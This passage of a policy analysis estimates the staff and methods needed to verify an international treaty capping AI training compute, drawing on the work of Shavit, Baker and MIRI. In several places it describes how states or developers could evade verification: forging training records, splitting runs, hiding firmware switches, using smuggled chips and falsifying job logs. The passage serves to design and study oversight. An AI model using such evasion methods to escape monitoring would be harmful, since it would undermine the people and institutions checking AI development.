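Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the number of inspectors to a tenth. Detecting the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, would take three inspectors. At that level, sampling would take so few people that the treaty body's size would depend on its other work. Stopping runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA has.

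The chip speed in the table is less certain than it looks. Shavit counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 can do 10¹⁵ per second. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because the major AI labs now widely train with them, and an H100 can do about twice as many of those. Counting 8-bit operations would raise the number of inspectors from 153 to about 302. But Shavit also assumes that chips always run at full speed. If they averaged 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, as in the earlier calculation of training times, the number would be 121, so the two corrections nearly cancel out.

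Growth in the number of chips makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock kept growing at that rate, 153 inspectors would become about 400 after one year and more than 1,000 after two. Shavit expected faster chips to increase the sample needed for a fixed threshold. He also expected better algorithms to let developers reach the same capability with smaller runs, which would push the threshold down. States could keep staffing constant by raising the threshold along with the stock, but that would permit larger runs.

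### A thousand chips per inspector

The inspection rate is the weakest number in the estimate. Shavit writes that one inspector "might be expected to verify at least 1000 chips a year", especially if the chips come to a central place, but he cites no trial or comparable inspection. Over 200 working days, that is five chips a day, which sounds manageable for reading serial numbers and logs. But the reason for sending people is to check that nobody has opened or altered a chip, and that could take longer.

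If each chip took half a working day, an inspector could examine 400 a year, and the body would need 382 inspectors instead of 153. If inspectors also had to travel, and spent only 52 days a year in the field as IAEA inspectors do, each could examine about 104 a year. The body would then need about 1,470 inspectors to catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

How much inspectors would travel depends on where the chips are. The 25 data centers on Epoch AI's June list with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents would supply about a third of the sample, or about 2,100 chips per site each year. At Shavit's rate, that would keep two inspectors busy at each site. Inspecting small sites would be much less efficient, because a site with 5,000 H100s would supply only about three sampled chips a month. With 2,500 such sites, inspectors would make around 29,000 visits a year, mostly to look at a handful of chips. That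 is about nine times the number of verifications the IAEA carries out each year.

This is a strong argument for bringing chips to the inspectors. Shavit points out that data centers generally keep chips in servers that staff can easily remove. Owners could take out the storage first, and some would prefer shipping servers to letting foreign inspectors into the building. But an H100 server typically holds eight chips, and a random sample would rarely pick two from the same server, so almost every sampled chip would require shipping a whole server. With 153,000 samples a year, that comes to about 420 servers a day. If each were away for a week, about 23,000 chips would be out of use at any time, a tolerable 0.1 percent of the stock. However, packing, sealing, insuring and reinstalling the servers would take a large staff, whether the treaty body or the owners employed them.

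### The logging firmware

The estimate depends on chips that log their own activity. The chips need to check that their firmware is genuine, refuse to run older versions that lack logging, and prove to outsiders which version they are running. Shavit noted in 2023 that many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that it might not be possible to add them later. Someone could use chips that cannot log to train a model without leaving evidence, so the system can detect only runs too large for those chips.

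The firmware also needs the location of the weights in a chip's memory, which varies from one training program to another. Shavit suggests either recording the program alongside the snapshot so that inspectors can locate the weights later, or requiring approval of each program before it runs. Requiring approval would give the treaty body a say in the daily work of every AI developer.

Companies use the same chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish this work from AI training. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Even a small exemption is a serious weakness at low thresholds. If it applied to 1 percent of 20 million H100s, those 200,000 chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours. Shavit mentions limiting the connections between exempt chips, but leaves open how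 inspectors would check this.

Saving snapshots also slows training. Chips in a large run work in step, so when one stops, the others may have to wait. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every nine seconds. If each interruption stopped the whole run for one second, the run would lose about 12 percent of its time. One snapshot per chip every 100 days would reduce the loss to about 1 percent, but fewer of the sampled chips would hold evidence, so the number of inspectors needed would rise from 153 to 560. The increase is much easier to accept with a high threshold. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a similar proportional increase would only take the number from 1.5 to about six.

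A government might also persuade a chipmaker to build in a hidden way to switch off the logging. Shavit sees this as a problem when powerful states check one another's compliance, and recommends publishing the designs of the chip's security parts so that rivals can examine them. He doesn't count the engineers needed to do this.

Simpler inspections could begin without any of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to check that declared chips stay where they are. According to the paper, this could start immediately if states granted access. These inspections would not show what the chips had computed.

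### Can inspectors trust the training records?

A snapshot is useful only if inspectors can tell a true training record from a false one. Shavit proposes checking the record by repeating short segments of the training run, each between two saved copies of the model. Repeating the whole run would settle most cases, but it would take as much computing as the original, and small random differences between chips mean that a repeat never gives exactly the same weights. The segments would be rerun on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world, so that the developer's data stay secret.

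Shavit left open the hardest problem, which is detecting forged training records. A state could use more computing to forge a record than it used for the illegal run, and in 2023 no known method could reliably rule this out. An obvious way to evade a FLOP limit is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce.

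Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then tested ways of spotting forgeries. Their main test relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen than on similar examples it hasn't. If a saved copy of the model really came after a certain batch of data, this advantage should be greatest in that copy. Inspectors can check this with 1 percent of the data. The team tried the test on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, saving 18 copies during training, and on three published models with up to one billion parameters.

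One forgery joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the final model's earlier training. The test exposed it because the model's memory of older data stopped abruptly at the join. It also exposed made-up copies inserted between two real ones to smooth the gap. The test could not find extra data that the developer had left out of the record, since inspectors cannot test for examples they don't know about. In those cases, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment confirmed the cheating. Modest additions to only a few segments would still escape detection.

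These results are encouraging for small language models but provide little evidence about how the methods would hold up against a determined government. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure. Part of the protection requires the developer to fix the order of the data in advance. That part can't be used with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because those data don't exist until training is under way. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train advanced models, so a treaty could not rely on the 2023 methods alone.

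The tests without repeated segments use 1.3 percent as much computing as the original run. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is only about 1,500 days of work for one H100. To check every run, inspectors would need another 13,000 H100s for every million that companies keep busy with training. At Epoch AI's figures for construction costs, a site of that size would cost roughly $400 million to $640 million, well above what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification in a year. Inspectors could check only some of the records, but they would then have only the developer's word for any run they skipped.

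Inspectors would have to look beyond the famous AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing used less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably runs other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and videos. One piece of a model doesn't show whether it came from a large training run or a small one, so Shavit would require a record for every run that turns up in the sample. Analysts would have to sort through all of these records, and many ordinary businesses would have to keep terabytes of old training data until the inspectors had finished.

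### Staff outside the 232

Shavit writes that a bureaucracy similar in size to the IAEA could monitor training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but his calculation covers only the people who examine chips. If the organization had the same ratio of other safeguards staff to inspectors as the IAEA, it would have about 715 staff in total, including the 232 inspectors.

Inspectors would also have other duties at the sites. The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, would have them count chips, audit security and set up cameras as well as look for tampering. This extra work does not grow with the size of Shavit's sample, so a high threshold would not reduce it.

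The chip register needs its own staff. Shavit would start at the factories, where cameras could monitor the key machines. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The wafers then go to a larger number of other companies for cutting and packaging. Somebody has to track the chips through each step, record every later sale, and investigate when an owner reports the destruction of a large number of chips. Shavit expects an international group of governments to do this but gives no figure for its staff.

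Inspectors cannot sample a chip that is missing from the register. Epoch AI's median estimate puts the smuggled chips in China at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s. Together, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours at the full speed Shavit assumes.

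## Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed. Mauricio Baker, writing at the same time and using a version of the same equation, asked whether inspecting AI chips would burden states more than nuclear inspections already do. An appendix to Baker's 2023 report compares the two on three measures: inspections per year, items examined relative to world output, and output lost during inspections. On each measure, Baker finds that AI inspections would be less burdensome than the IAEA's or about the same.

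"Roughly the same" covers anything up to ten times as much. Baker describes the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations based on "extremely rough approximations" and warns against treating them as robust predictions. They are precise enough for their purpose, which was to see whether cost alone would rule out a treaty. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if states adopted a nuclear arms control system despite a difficulty at least as bad, and the system worked.

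### The inspections behind the numbers

Baker imagines a treaty with three duties. States must make sure that advanced AI chips have certain features, including a unique identifier. They must report where all these chips are, along with the machines that make them. And they must keep data-center chips in declared buildings, apart from limited time in transit. Another appendix works out how inspectors could check this, mostly with methods borrowed from nuclear arms control:

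| Inspection | Where | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion detection | Data centers, chip stores, chip factories | Choose identifiers at random and check that those chips are there |
| Tampering detection | Same places | Choose chips at random and look for alterations |
| Undeclared items | Same places | Count chips, search other rooms and watch the exits; in factories, look for unreported chip-making machines |
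| Design verification | Data centers, chip factories | Compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms |
| Elimination | Disposal sites | Watch the destruction of chips and machines |
| Challenge inspection | Any location | Resolve a suspicion about a particular site |
| Gate monitoring | Chip factories, perhaps major suppliers | Stay at the site and check what goes in and out |

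Inspectors could combine several of these checks in one visit. Cameras, satellite images, purchasing records and informants would provide further evidence. Data centers might also have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator could not claim to have just shipped the one the inspectors asked for. Baker counts at least five layers of defense against hidden chips and three against tampering. Baker presents the design to show that such checks are possible and does not recommend it as policy.

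The sampling calculation covers only the first two rows of the table. Gate monitoring alone could need more staff than either row. At thirty people per factory, as at Votkinsk, two dozen advanced chip factories would need 720 people, and none of Baker's three measures includes these staff.

### Inspections per year

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections in each of 2019 and 2020. Baker compares this with an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers, and presumably far fewer held advanced AI chips. A body that made 2,900 inspections a year could visit 1,000 sites about three times each, or 100 sites 29 times each. Chip factories would add few sites, since the four big manufacturers Baker checked each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. If the number of sites grew too fast, states could limit how many they authorized.

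How often inspectors could visit each site depends on the minimum size of site the treaty covers. With 2,900 inspections a year, they could visit each of the 25 largest sites on Epoch AI's June list about twice a week. If they also had to cover 2,500 small sites, they could visit each one little more than once a year.

Inspections also differ in the work they take, so two inspectorates that carry out the same number of inspections could need very different numbers of staff. An IAEA article that Baker cites describes checks of a large facility's full inventory that take up to ten inspectors and last 7 to 14 days. That is at most 140 inspector-days, about 30 times the agency's current average for an inspection. Searching a data center with eight buildings for undeclared chips could take a similar amount of work.

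### Items examined

For the second measure, Baker calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year:

```
n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Baker's value |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | Chips to examine per year | 58,000 to 580,000 (the result) |
| *F* | Rounds of checking per year | 1 |
| *p* | Detection probability | 0.9 |
| *M* | Chips used in the violation | 10,000 to 100,000, for a year |
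| *N* | Chips in the stock | 2.5 billion |

The formula is a simpler version of Shavit's that omits the probability that a chip holds no snapshot. With these values, it equals about 2.3 × *N*/*M*.

Baker's figure of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately high, at 125 times the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts today. For 20 million chips, the formula gives a sample of only 460 to 4,600 a year.

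The IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year. Baker adds 140,000 items from full inventories, assuming that inspectors take an inventory at 80 percent of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each, which brings the total to 165,000. Even with 2.5 billion chips, AI inspectors would therefore examine between about a third and 3.5 times as many items as the IAEA. The figure of 250 items per facility is a guess, which Baker considers low because a single facility can hold more than a hundred tonnes of material in many forms.

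Baker then divides both totals by world output to allow for further growth in the number of chips. At an assumed $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world spends on research and development. Doubling that stock would presumably require roughly doubling the world economy, so inspections would grow no faster than the world's ability to pay for them. If spending on chips instead rose to 20 percent of world output, the ratio would worsen at most eightfold.

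This argument weakens as chips get faster, because *M* is a number of chips and a training threshold is a number of FLOP. If chips became ten times as fast, a run of the same size would need a tenth as many of them, and the sample would have to be ten times as large. The upper estimate of 580,000 would become 5.8 million, or 35 times the IAEA's total, even if the stock didn't grow. Baker's result holds over time only if states raise the threshold as chips improve.

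### A hundredth of Shavit's sample

For a stock of 10 million chips and a violation that uses 10,000 of them, Baker's formula gives about 2,300 examinations a year. Shavit gets 232,000 for the same stock and the same 90 percent detection probability. The inputs account for the whole difference. The breakdown below is arithmetic from the two papers, neither of which makes the comparison, and it treats Shavit's run as lasting 30 days:

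| | Baker | Shavit | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used in the violation | 10,000 | 1,270 | × 7.9 |
| Rounds of checking per year | 1 | 12.2 | × 12.2 |
| Share of those chips holding evidence | 100% | 95% | × 1.05 |
| Chips examined per year | 2,300 | 232,000 | × 101 |

Baker's and Shavit's estimates are based on catching training runs of very different sizes. The smallest violation Baker's formula is set to catch is 10,000 chips running for a year. At the chip speed Shavit assumes, that would be about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 96 times the training run he used to estimate 232 inspectors. On H100s it would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not far below the largest known run. Baker's reference point was Google's PaLM, which used 6,000 chips for two months, only a tenth as much chip time as that violation. Putting Baker's violation into Shavit's equation gives about 2,400 chips a year,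 so the two methods agree almost exactly when they have the same target.

Yearly checks save work, but inspectors might not find a short run until many months after it ended. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the model might be out of date by the time inspectors found it. Repeating Baker's search every 30 days would take about 28,000 examinations a year for 10 million chips.

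A more recent paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), covers smaller operations, defining large-scale use as thousands of chips for multiple months. For a three-month run on 5,000 chips, with quarterly checks, the 2023 formula would require about 18,400 examinations a year, eight times as many as for the original violation.

### Output lost to inspections

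Inspections also interrupt work. Baker puts sales of nuclear energy at 0.4 percent of world output and assumes that the average facility loses two days of production a year to safeguards inspections. The loss is then 0.4 percent × 2/365, or about 0.002 percent of world output.

For AI, Baker uses the smaller violation of 10,000 chips, for which inspectors would have to examine 0.023 percent of the stock each year. This share is nearly the same whether the world has 600,000 chips or 600 billion. Baker assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, as an extreme case, that AI chips produce the entire output of the world economy. The loss would then be 0.023 percent × 100/365, or 0.006 percent of world output, about three times the nuclear figure.

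The extreme assumption makes the result look worse for AI, while the large violation makes it look better. Changing each in turn gives a wide range:

| Violation to catch | Loss if chips produce all world output | Loss if they produce 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for a year | 0.006% | 0.00006% |
| Shavit's run of about 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6% | 0.006% |

Only the top left figure is Baker's. With the 1 percent share, inspections for the larger violation would cost far less than nuclear inspections, while those for Shavit's threshold would cost about three times as much as nuclear inspections. A treaty therefore easily passes this test if its threshold is high, but might not if it is low.

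Baker's allowance of 100 chip-days for each examination could be too small. Removing one chip from a large training run might hold up the other chips. If it stopped a run on 100,000 chips for an hour, the run would lose about 4,200 chip-days. Some checks might also destroy the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose strictest level includes destructive tests on samples of hardware, though they consider that level not yet feasible. Destroying a chip with four years of use left would use up 1,460 chip-days, nearly 15 times the allowance.

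The nuclear figure is just as uncertain. The IAEA publications that Baker consulted give no average for lost production, and a plant might lose very little if inspectors came while it was already shut for maintenance. Baker also assumes that inspectors can verify how many chips a factory makes without interrupting production. If they can't, the AI losses could be much higher.

### Chips and visits without staff

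None of the three measures is an estimate of how many people the body would employ. Baker would have needed to know how long it takes to examine a chip to convert the sample into a number of inspectors. At Shavit's untested rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, 580,000 examinations would take 580 inspectors and 58,000 would take 58. The sample of 4,600 for today's stock would take about five. A budget would also need figures for pay, travel, analysts and equipment.

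The third measure counts only what operators lose, not the inspectorate's costs. If world output is $100 trillion, a round figure close to what Baker's other calculations imply, the nuclear loss of 0.002 percent is about $2 billion a year, roughly ten times what the IAEA budgets for nuclear verification. If Baker's guess of two lost days is close, disruption at the sites matters more to the states and companies under inspection than the inspectors' salaries do.

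### Would states accept the cost?

The comparison is good evidence that a treaty limited to very large training runs need not fail because it requires too many inspections. It is weaker evidence about the other costs, because chips need features that make verification possible, and Baker leaves the costs of making and using those features to future research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected that states could get around the technical methods until there was substantial progress on them.

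Baker also doubted in 2023 that governments would pay as much for AI security as for nuclear security, because they gave AI security a lower priority. An average across the world economy also doesn't show who would bear the cost. IAEA inspectors take a yearly inventory at the majority of about 700 nuclear facilities worldwide, whereas five companies hold most AI computing capacity, so these companies and their governments would have to accept most of the interruptions.

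Concerns about disruption and expense have influenced past negotiations. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team for New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, heard complaints from the US military about interruptions to its operations, and the negotiators streamlined the inspections. When states discussed wider powers for the IAEA in the 1990s, developing countries worried that new inspections would take money from technical assistance.

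But states also had objections that cheaper inspections would not have addressed, such as the risk of industrial espionage and the loss of national sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes protecting trade secrets by inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

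The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the agency had no model inspection agreement until thirteen years after it was founded. Baker recommends that AI verification also start with a limited system whose powers can grow. At the IAEA, changes that needed only a majority vote, such as new inspection technology, came into use years sooner than changes that each national legislature had to ratify.

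## Proposals that keep inspectors at data centers

Shavit's and Baker's designs both need chips with features that many existing chips lack. Some authors want a treaty to start sooner and would use people in place of the missing technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the most detailed plan, a draft treaty with notes on each article. They want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task, which they think could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states could join.

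### Runs that finish in an afternoon

The agreement's training thresholds are far below the size of today's largest runs:

| Size of run, in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a finished model | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴, for a new model | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No oversight |

The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was 500 times the limit for a new model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms.

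Occasional visits would catch very little with a limit this low. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours, and 10,000 could do it in a day and a half. The agreement therefore requires continuous on-site verification of how declared data centers use their chips.

It applies to any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. Chips in different places also count as one group if they work together or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

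### Moving the chips within 120 days

States would have 120 days to find these groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each group's location, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centers could stay where they are, with their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

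After that, a state would have to get approval and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the verification body certified their destruction.

If a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were in clusters too small to monitor in place, states would initially have to move about 17,000 a day to meet the deadline. Running the relocated chips would take two or three times the IT power of OpenAI's Abilene site. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centers within days or weeks, but accept that moving chips could take longer if states first have to build space for them. They also describe a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30.

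Consolidating chips affects staffing because the agreement lets the verification body limit the number of sites. States must not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and they must consolidate further if the body asks. The text also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours.

If all 20 million H100-equivalents were in 100 sites, the average site would hold 200,000. Only 25 sites on Epoch AI's June list had at least 100,000, so fitting them all into 100 sites would probably take years of construction. With 500 sites, the average would be 40,000, which is much closer to the size of existing sites.

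### Approving runs on site

Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the run's size. On-site inspectors from both the US and China would have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site. The verification body could request copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

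If 1 percent of the world's AI chips were training models at any time, in runs averaging 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would receive about 50,000 applications a year. If each government spent two working days on each one, the reviews alone would take about 940 people. The agreement's restrictions on AI research would probably reduce that number of applications, but nobody has published an estimate of how many there would be.

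The verification body would also coordinate the monitoring of chip production from the factory to the finished server, help interview AI researchers, and place auditors in organizations that might be doing banned research. Inspectors could make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

The agreement divides the body into seven technical divisions but gives no staff numbers. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would set the budget, and its members would pay for it. Both countries would also do their own verification through their intelligence agencies, so the body's budget would be only part of the total cost.

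### Chips that must be switched off

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds and 16-chip limit. It gives the work to a single International Superintelligence Agency funded by all member states. Its authors call their numbers guesses. In this version, a training run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. An agency with too few reviewers would have to keep extending deadlines or let runs start unchecked.

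*Article VII* of the draft treaty requires owners to switch off chips whose use the agency cannot verify. Inspectors or another approved method must continually confirm that the chips stay off. The MIRI agreement contains the same rule. According to that agreement, current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security flaws that owners could exploit. Until that changes, the chips would likely have to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

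Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking what running chips are doing. Inspectors could measure the site's power supply, including any backup generators. MIRI's earlier study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, points out that chips also need racks, cooling and network equipment, so inspectors could see at a glance that chips stacked on a table were not in use.

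Switching off a data center's AI chips would be very expensive for the owner. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, they lose about $2.1 million in value each day they stand idle. That would pay about 20 inspectors for a year at $105,000 each, the middle of the pay range for IAEA and OPCW inspectors. Owners would therefore have good reason to accept inspectors, and even to pay for them, if that kept the chips running.

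### Counting chips and watching the doors

The simplest inspections in MIRI's study of mechanisms start with counting the declared chips. If owners might move chips between visits, inspectors would add cameras and share control of the exits, much as American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Data centers already have fences and cameras, so much of the equipment is familiar.

The cameras should point at the chips so they can record anyone removing, replacing or tampering with them. Inspectors could also compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. This would help expose undeclared chips, but it works poorly in buildings that mix old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers.

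The study rates each method by its feasibility and how long it would take to develop. Counting chips scores high and would take less than a year. Jointly monitored exits also score high, but could take up to two years. The entries for inspections and cameras don't include prices, staff numbers or the number of cameras per site.

If one camera could watch 40 servers with eight H100s each, covering 20 million H100s would take 62,500 cameras, about 45 times as many as the IAEA has. People would have to install and maintain the cameras and review the footage. The study suggests that AI systems trusted by both sides could search the video for violations, which would save much of the labor if the two sides could agree on such a system.

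Inspectors could read the code to find out what the chips are computing. According to the study, this is not technically difficult and could be ready in one to two years, but inspectors might not know whether the code they saw was the code running on the chips.

Inspectors could also read the code once while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic, and then check only whether later measurements matched. This would save time at sites that run the same few models for months. They would have to read the code again after every major change.

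### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) relies on people even more. It proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection," in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centers and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything.

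Engineers at an AI company run their work on its chips as separate computing jobs, which the company logs. Inspectors would find the jobs that use the most computing and check whether each was for research into more capable AI. They would also question employees and examine the hardware. AI systems, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust, would search the records and pass possible violations to a person. Inspectors could also restrict how long AI agents work on their own and monitor how much computing the company uses to run its models internally.

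It makes sense for a small staff to check the largest jobs first, since a banned training run needs a lot of computing. But according to MIRI's study of mechanisms, a developer could easily cheat a simple log of jobs by splitting one run into many small ones. Inspectors would be more likely to notice that the jobs belonged together if they could read the code and question the engineers.

The AI Frontiers proposal would have inspectors use monitoring systems that the companies already operate. A government determined to cheat could order a company to falsify its logs or do prohibited work elsewhere. MIRI's study assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to deceive inspectors.

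According to the AI Frontiers article, governments could probably implement the inspections quickly at home, and a global version could be "low cost". The article gives no figures for inspectors, companies, data centers, set-up time or money. The number of staff would depend on the number of companies as well as data centers, since inspectors would be based at both.

The three MIRI and AI Frontiers texts contain very few of the numbers needed for a staffing estimate:

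| | Scher and colleagues, agreement text | *Mechanisms*, on inspections and cameras | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | No number | No number | No number |
| Sites | All above 16 H100-equivalents, no count | About 500 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts | No number |
| Time | 120 days to declare and move chips | Under 1 year for counting, under 2 for exits | No number |
| Cost | No number | No number | "Low cost" |

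### Ten people for two posts

The missing staff numbers for continuous presence can be estimated from working hours. If one employee works about 1,700 of the 8,760 hours in a year, keeping one post filled at all times takes about 5.2 people. The earlier illustration gave a slightly higher number because it assumed 1,600 hours.

The MIRI agreement doesn't say how many inspectors should be on duty, so suppose each site has two posts, one for an American inspector and one for a Chinese inspector. The table compares this arrangement with having two resident inspectors per site who work ordinary hours.

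| | 100 sites | 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Two posts filled at all hours | 1,030 people | 5,150 people |
| Their yearly pay, at $105,000 each | $108 million | $541 million |
| Two resident inspectors | 200 people | 1,000 people |
| Their yearly pay, at $105,000 each | $21 million | $105 million |

The inspectors in the top row would outnumber the IAEA's 275 regular inspectors by almost four to one with 100 sites and by 19 to one with 500. These figures exclude analysts, managers, housing, travel and the staff who review training runs. If each government wanted two of its own inspectors on duty, so that nobody worked alone, the numbers in the top row would double.

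Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for continuous inspection that would lead to very different budgets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two people each working 1,700 hours a year could cover at most 39 percent of the year. Meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. Applied to data centers, which run day and night, that rule would require an inspector at all hours.

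Resident inspectors might be enough if cameras and seals recorded what happened while the inspectors were away. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s could start and finish in one night, and inspectors would learn about it the next morning at the earliest. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how quickly the developer could copy the model to another site.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

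Governments are most likely to object that foreign inspectors would be spies. According to MIRI's study of mechanisms, governments may one day guard AI code and model weights as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Many data centers also hold customers' private data or do military work, and the 16-chip limit would cover military sites that have nothing to do with AI.

The MIRI agreement calls for supervising inspectors' access to data and keeping a log of what they see. Military and other sensitive sites could rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that states might see different rules for different sites as unfair. A state could also abuse the exception by hiding a training run at a military site.

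MIRI's study suggests that inspectors who read code could live at the site and have little contact with their home country. That could protect secrets, but it would make the jobs harder to fill and probably more expensive.

AI Frontiers instead argues that AI companies cannot keep their secrets from foreign governments anyway. Employees change jobs and publish research, governments can bribe or threaten them, and hackers can break into company networks. This argument is reasonable for research ideas that already circulate among companies, but much less persuasive for military work and customers' data. A company that has lost some secrets to spies may still refuse to hand over the rest.

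Inspectors who only guard doors and count chips would learn far less than inspectors who read code. A verification body could therefore reduce the risk by employing many guards and few code readers, but it would then know less about what the chips were doing.

### Finding enough specialists

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Filling two posts at each of 500 sites with people of that quality would take slightly more than 5,000 people. Senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 a year, so employing even one per site would add $50 million a year to the pay bill for 100 sites.

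Most posts wouldn't need such people, and AI systems could do some of the reading. A ban on advanced AI development would also put many researchers out of work. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, as a model for giving AI researchers an alternative to banned work. Some of the AI researchers could become inspectors, though each government would worry about whom the other side had hired.

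Training might be a bigger problem than recruitment. At the IAEA's recent rate of about 22 new inspectors a year, training 1,030 people would take about 47 years. A treaty with a 120-day deadline would have to start with staff borrowed from national agencies, and many sites might have to switch off their chips until an inspector arrived.

### Is sixteen chips too low?

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about a thousand years to match the computation used in the largest known training run. A limit of 16 H100s seems too strict, since it would affect universities and small companies that could never train a leading model.

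Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s to match their ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That many chips would need two years for such a run, which is slow enough to discourage it, while 64 could finish in six months. Better algorithms have also cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years despite the agreement's ban on such research, 16 H100s could then train a model as good as today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in under three months. Scher and colleagues say the verification body might have to lower the limit to eight.

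The limit on cluster size is already too high for one of the agreement's own rules, the cap on further training of a finished model. Sixteen H100s could reach that cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Developers might also combine many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's study of mechanisms describes this as a serious problem and expresses doubt that a treaty could safely ignore sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

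The proposal sets the limit at 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. According to the proposal, finding clusters with fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult. Stationing inspectors at every small cluster would also be impractical, because a cluster of 24 H100s costs about $750,000 to buy, while staffing two inspector posts there would cost over $1 million a year in pay. Small owners would almost certainly have to move their chips into shared data centers or sell enough to get below the limit.

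## Designs that replace visits with monitoring hardware

Because round-the-clock inspection takes so many people, several research groups have designed equipment to do the monitoring instead. It could sit inside the chips, on the cables between them, or where the cables leave the building. People would still have to install the equipment, guard it and investigate its alarms.

### Six layers, three of them human

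Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for a 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute, and sorted the options into six "layers" of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat every layer in use. The last column of this table is inferred from how each layer works.

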